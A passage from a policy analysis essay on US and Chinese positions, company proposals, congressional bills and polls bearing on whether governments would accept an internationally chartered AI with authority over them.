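| September 2026 | A dialogue on risks and benefits, and a channel for incidents | The name "super intelligence" (White House); a central role for the UN (Chinese foreign ministry) |
| November 2026 | Nothing on military AI | AI to remain under human control (Xi); humans to take part in military decisions (Bessent) |

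The November understanding is weaker than an earlier one. When Joe Biden and Xi met in Peru in November 2024, both governments recorded in their accounts of the meeting that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was only a sentence in both accounts, though Werbach calls it a signed agreement.

### Joint rules for AI and rule by an AI

Progress towards joint rules on AI is poor evidence that Washington or Beijing would cede control to a chartered AI. Under a treaty that limits training runs, for example, people still make and enforce the rules. A government might even sign such a treaty to prevent an AI from ever gaining authority over it.

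Washington and Beijing have objected to different parts of the idea of an internationally chartered AI. Washington rejects an international authority over AI. Beijing would welcome an international body but insists that humans remain in control of the technology.

China's formula could permit some kinds of chartered AI, because it does not specify which humans must have control. An AI that checked a treaty and reported to inspectors would clearly satisfy it. An AI that enforced rules under a human board with the power to switch it off might also satisfy it, but one that no government could correct would not. According to Bessent's account of the military understanding, a person would also have to approve any major operation against a state that broke the charter before an AI could launch it.

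A government that expects to bargain has reason to use official statements to make its win-set (the range of agreements it could get approved at home) look small. Both presidents were also speaking partly to domestic audiences. But such statements can actually shrink the win-set, because a president who has called international supervision a globalist scheme would hurt himself politically by accepting it later.

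### What the companies want

Some heads of AI companies want more oversight than Trump does. In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI went to the UN to ask for it (Roytburg 2026, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*). Amodei also called for a slowdown that month, and Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the call.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed legislation that would require frontier AI companies to assess the risks of their models, let outsiders test them and admit evaluators to their laboratories. The government could block dangerous training runs. A company might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

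Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to keep out competitors. This is plausible, since large companies can afford compliance more easily than small ones. But the risks could still be real, and a rule that benefits a company can also be good for the public.

If Chinese developers did not wait as well, one delay of two or three months under the plan would use up between a fifth and two-fifths of an American lead of seven to nine months. That gives companies that support the plan a reason to want China bound by similar rules, but not to want a common AI in charge of both countries. Amodei's proposal leaves the decisions with the US government.

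The idea of putting AI in charge caused a public dispute later in November. In *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (2026), Axios reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. Altman and Alexandr Wang of Meta said humans should stay in charge. In Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026), Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will. He distinguished between an AI that governs society and one that completes a task, such as driving a car, and said AI should remain subject to democratic processes. Axios stood by its report.

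None of the three executives defended rule by AI, though their companies might supply the system. A senator considering a charter would therefore hear objections from the White House and little support from the industry.

### Congress and public opinion

The strongest opponents of the AI race in Congress would probably oppose a chartered superintelligence too. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. The libertarian magazine Reason objected that the bill would criminalise today's AI. Congress has not passed it, and in November Casar prioritised a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. Legislators who back these bills might vote for a treaty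 that stopped the race, but the ban as introduced would outlaw even a chartered superintelligence in the United States.

Polls show wide support for international rules. In 2024 the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation asked 3,610 registered American voters whether the United States should work with other countries to create an international agency to set standards for large AI projects and inspect them. Large majorities of Republicans and Democrats were in favour. The respondents had first read a briefing and arguments on both sides, so the result shows what voters might think after a more balanced debate than a real ratification fight would give them.

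The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, surveyed 2,000 American adults in 2025 and found that 64% thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. These respondents might support a pause, but they would be very hard to persuade to accept a superintelligence with authority over their government.

A 2021 survey by IE University in Spain came closer to asking about government by AI. It asked 2,769 people in 11 countries how they would feel about reducing the number of national legislators and giving those seats to an AI with access to their data. In China 75% were in favour, as were 51% of Europeans, while 60% of Americans were against. The survey averaged about 250 respondents per country, so each national figure could be off by about six points, and it predates ChatGPT. China's legislature also has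 little independent power, so support for replacing its members doesn't show support for replacing the Party.

None of these surveys asked about an AI that answered to foreign governments as well as the respondent's own. A charter would combine international inspection, which most American voters like, with government by AI, which most Americans in the 2021 survey disliked. Opponents of the charter would campaign against government by AI.
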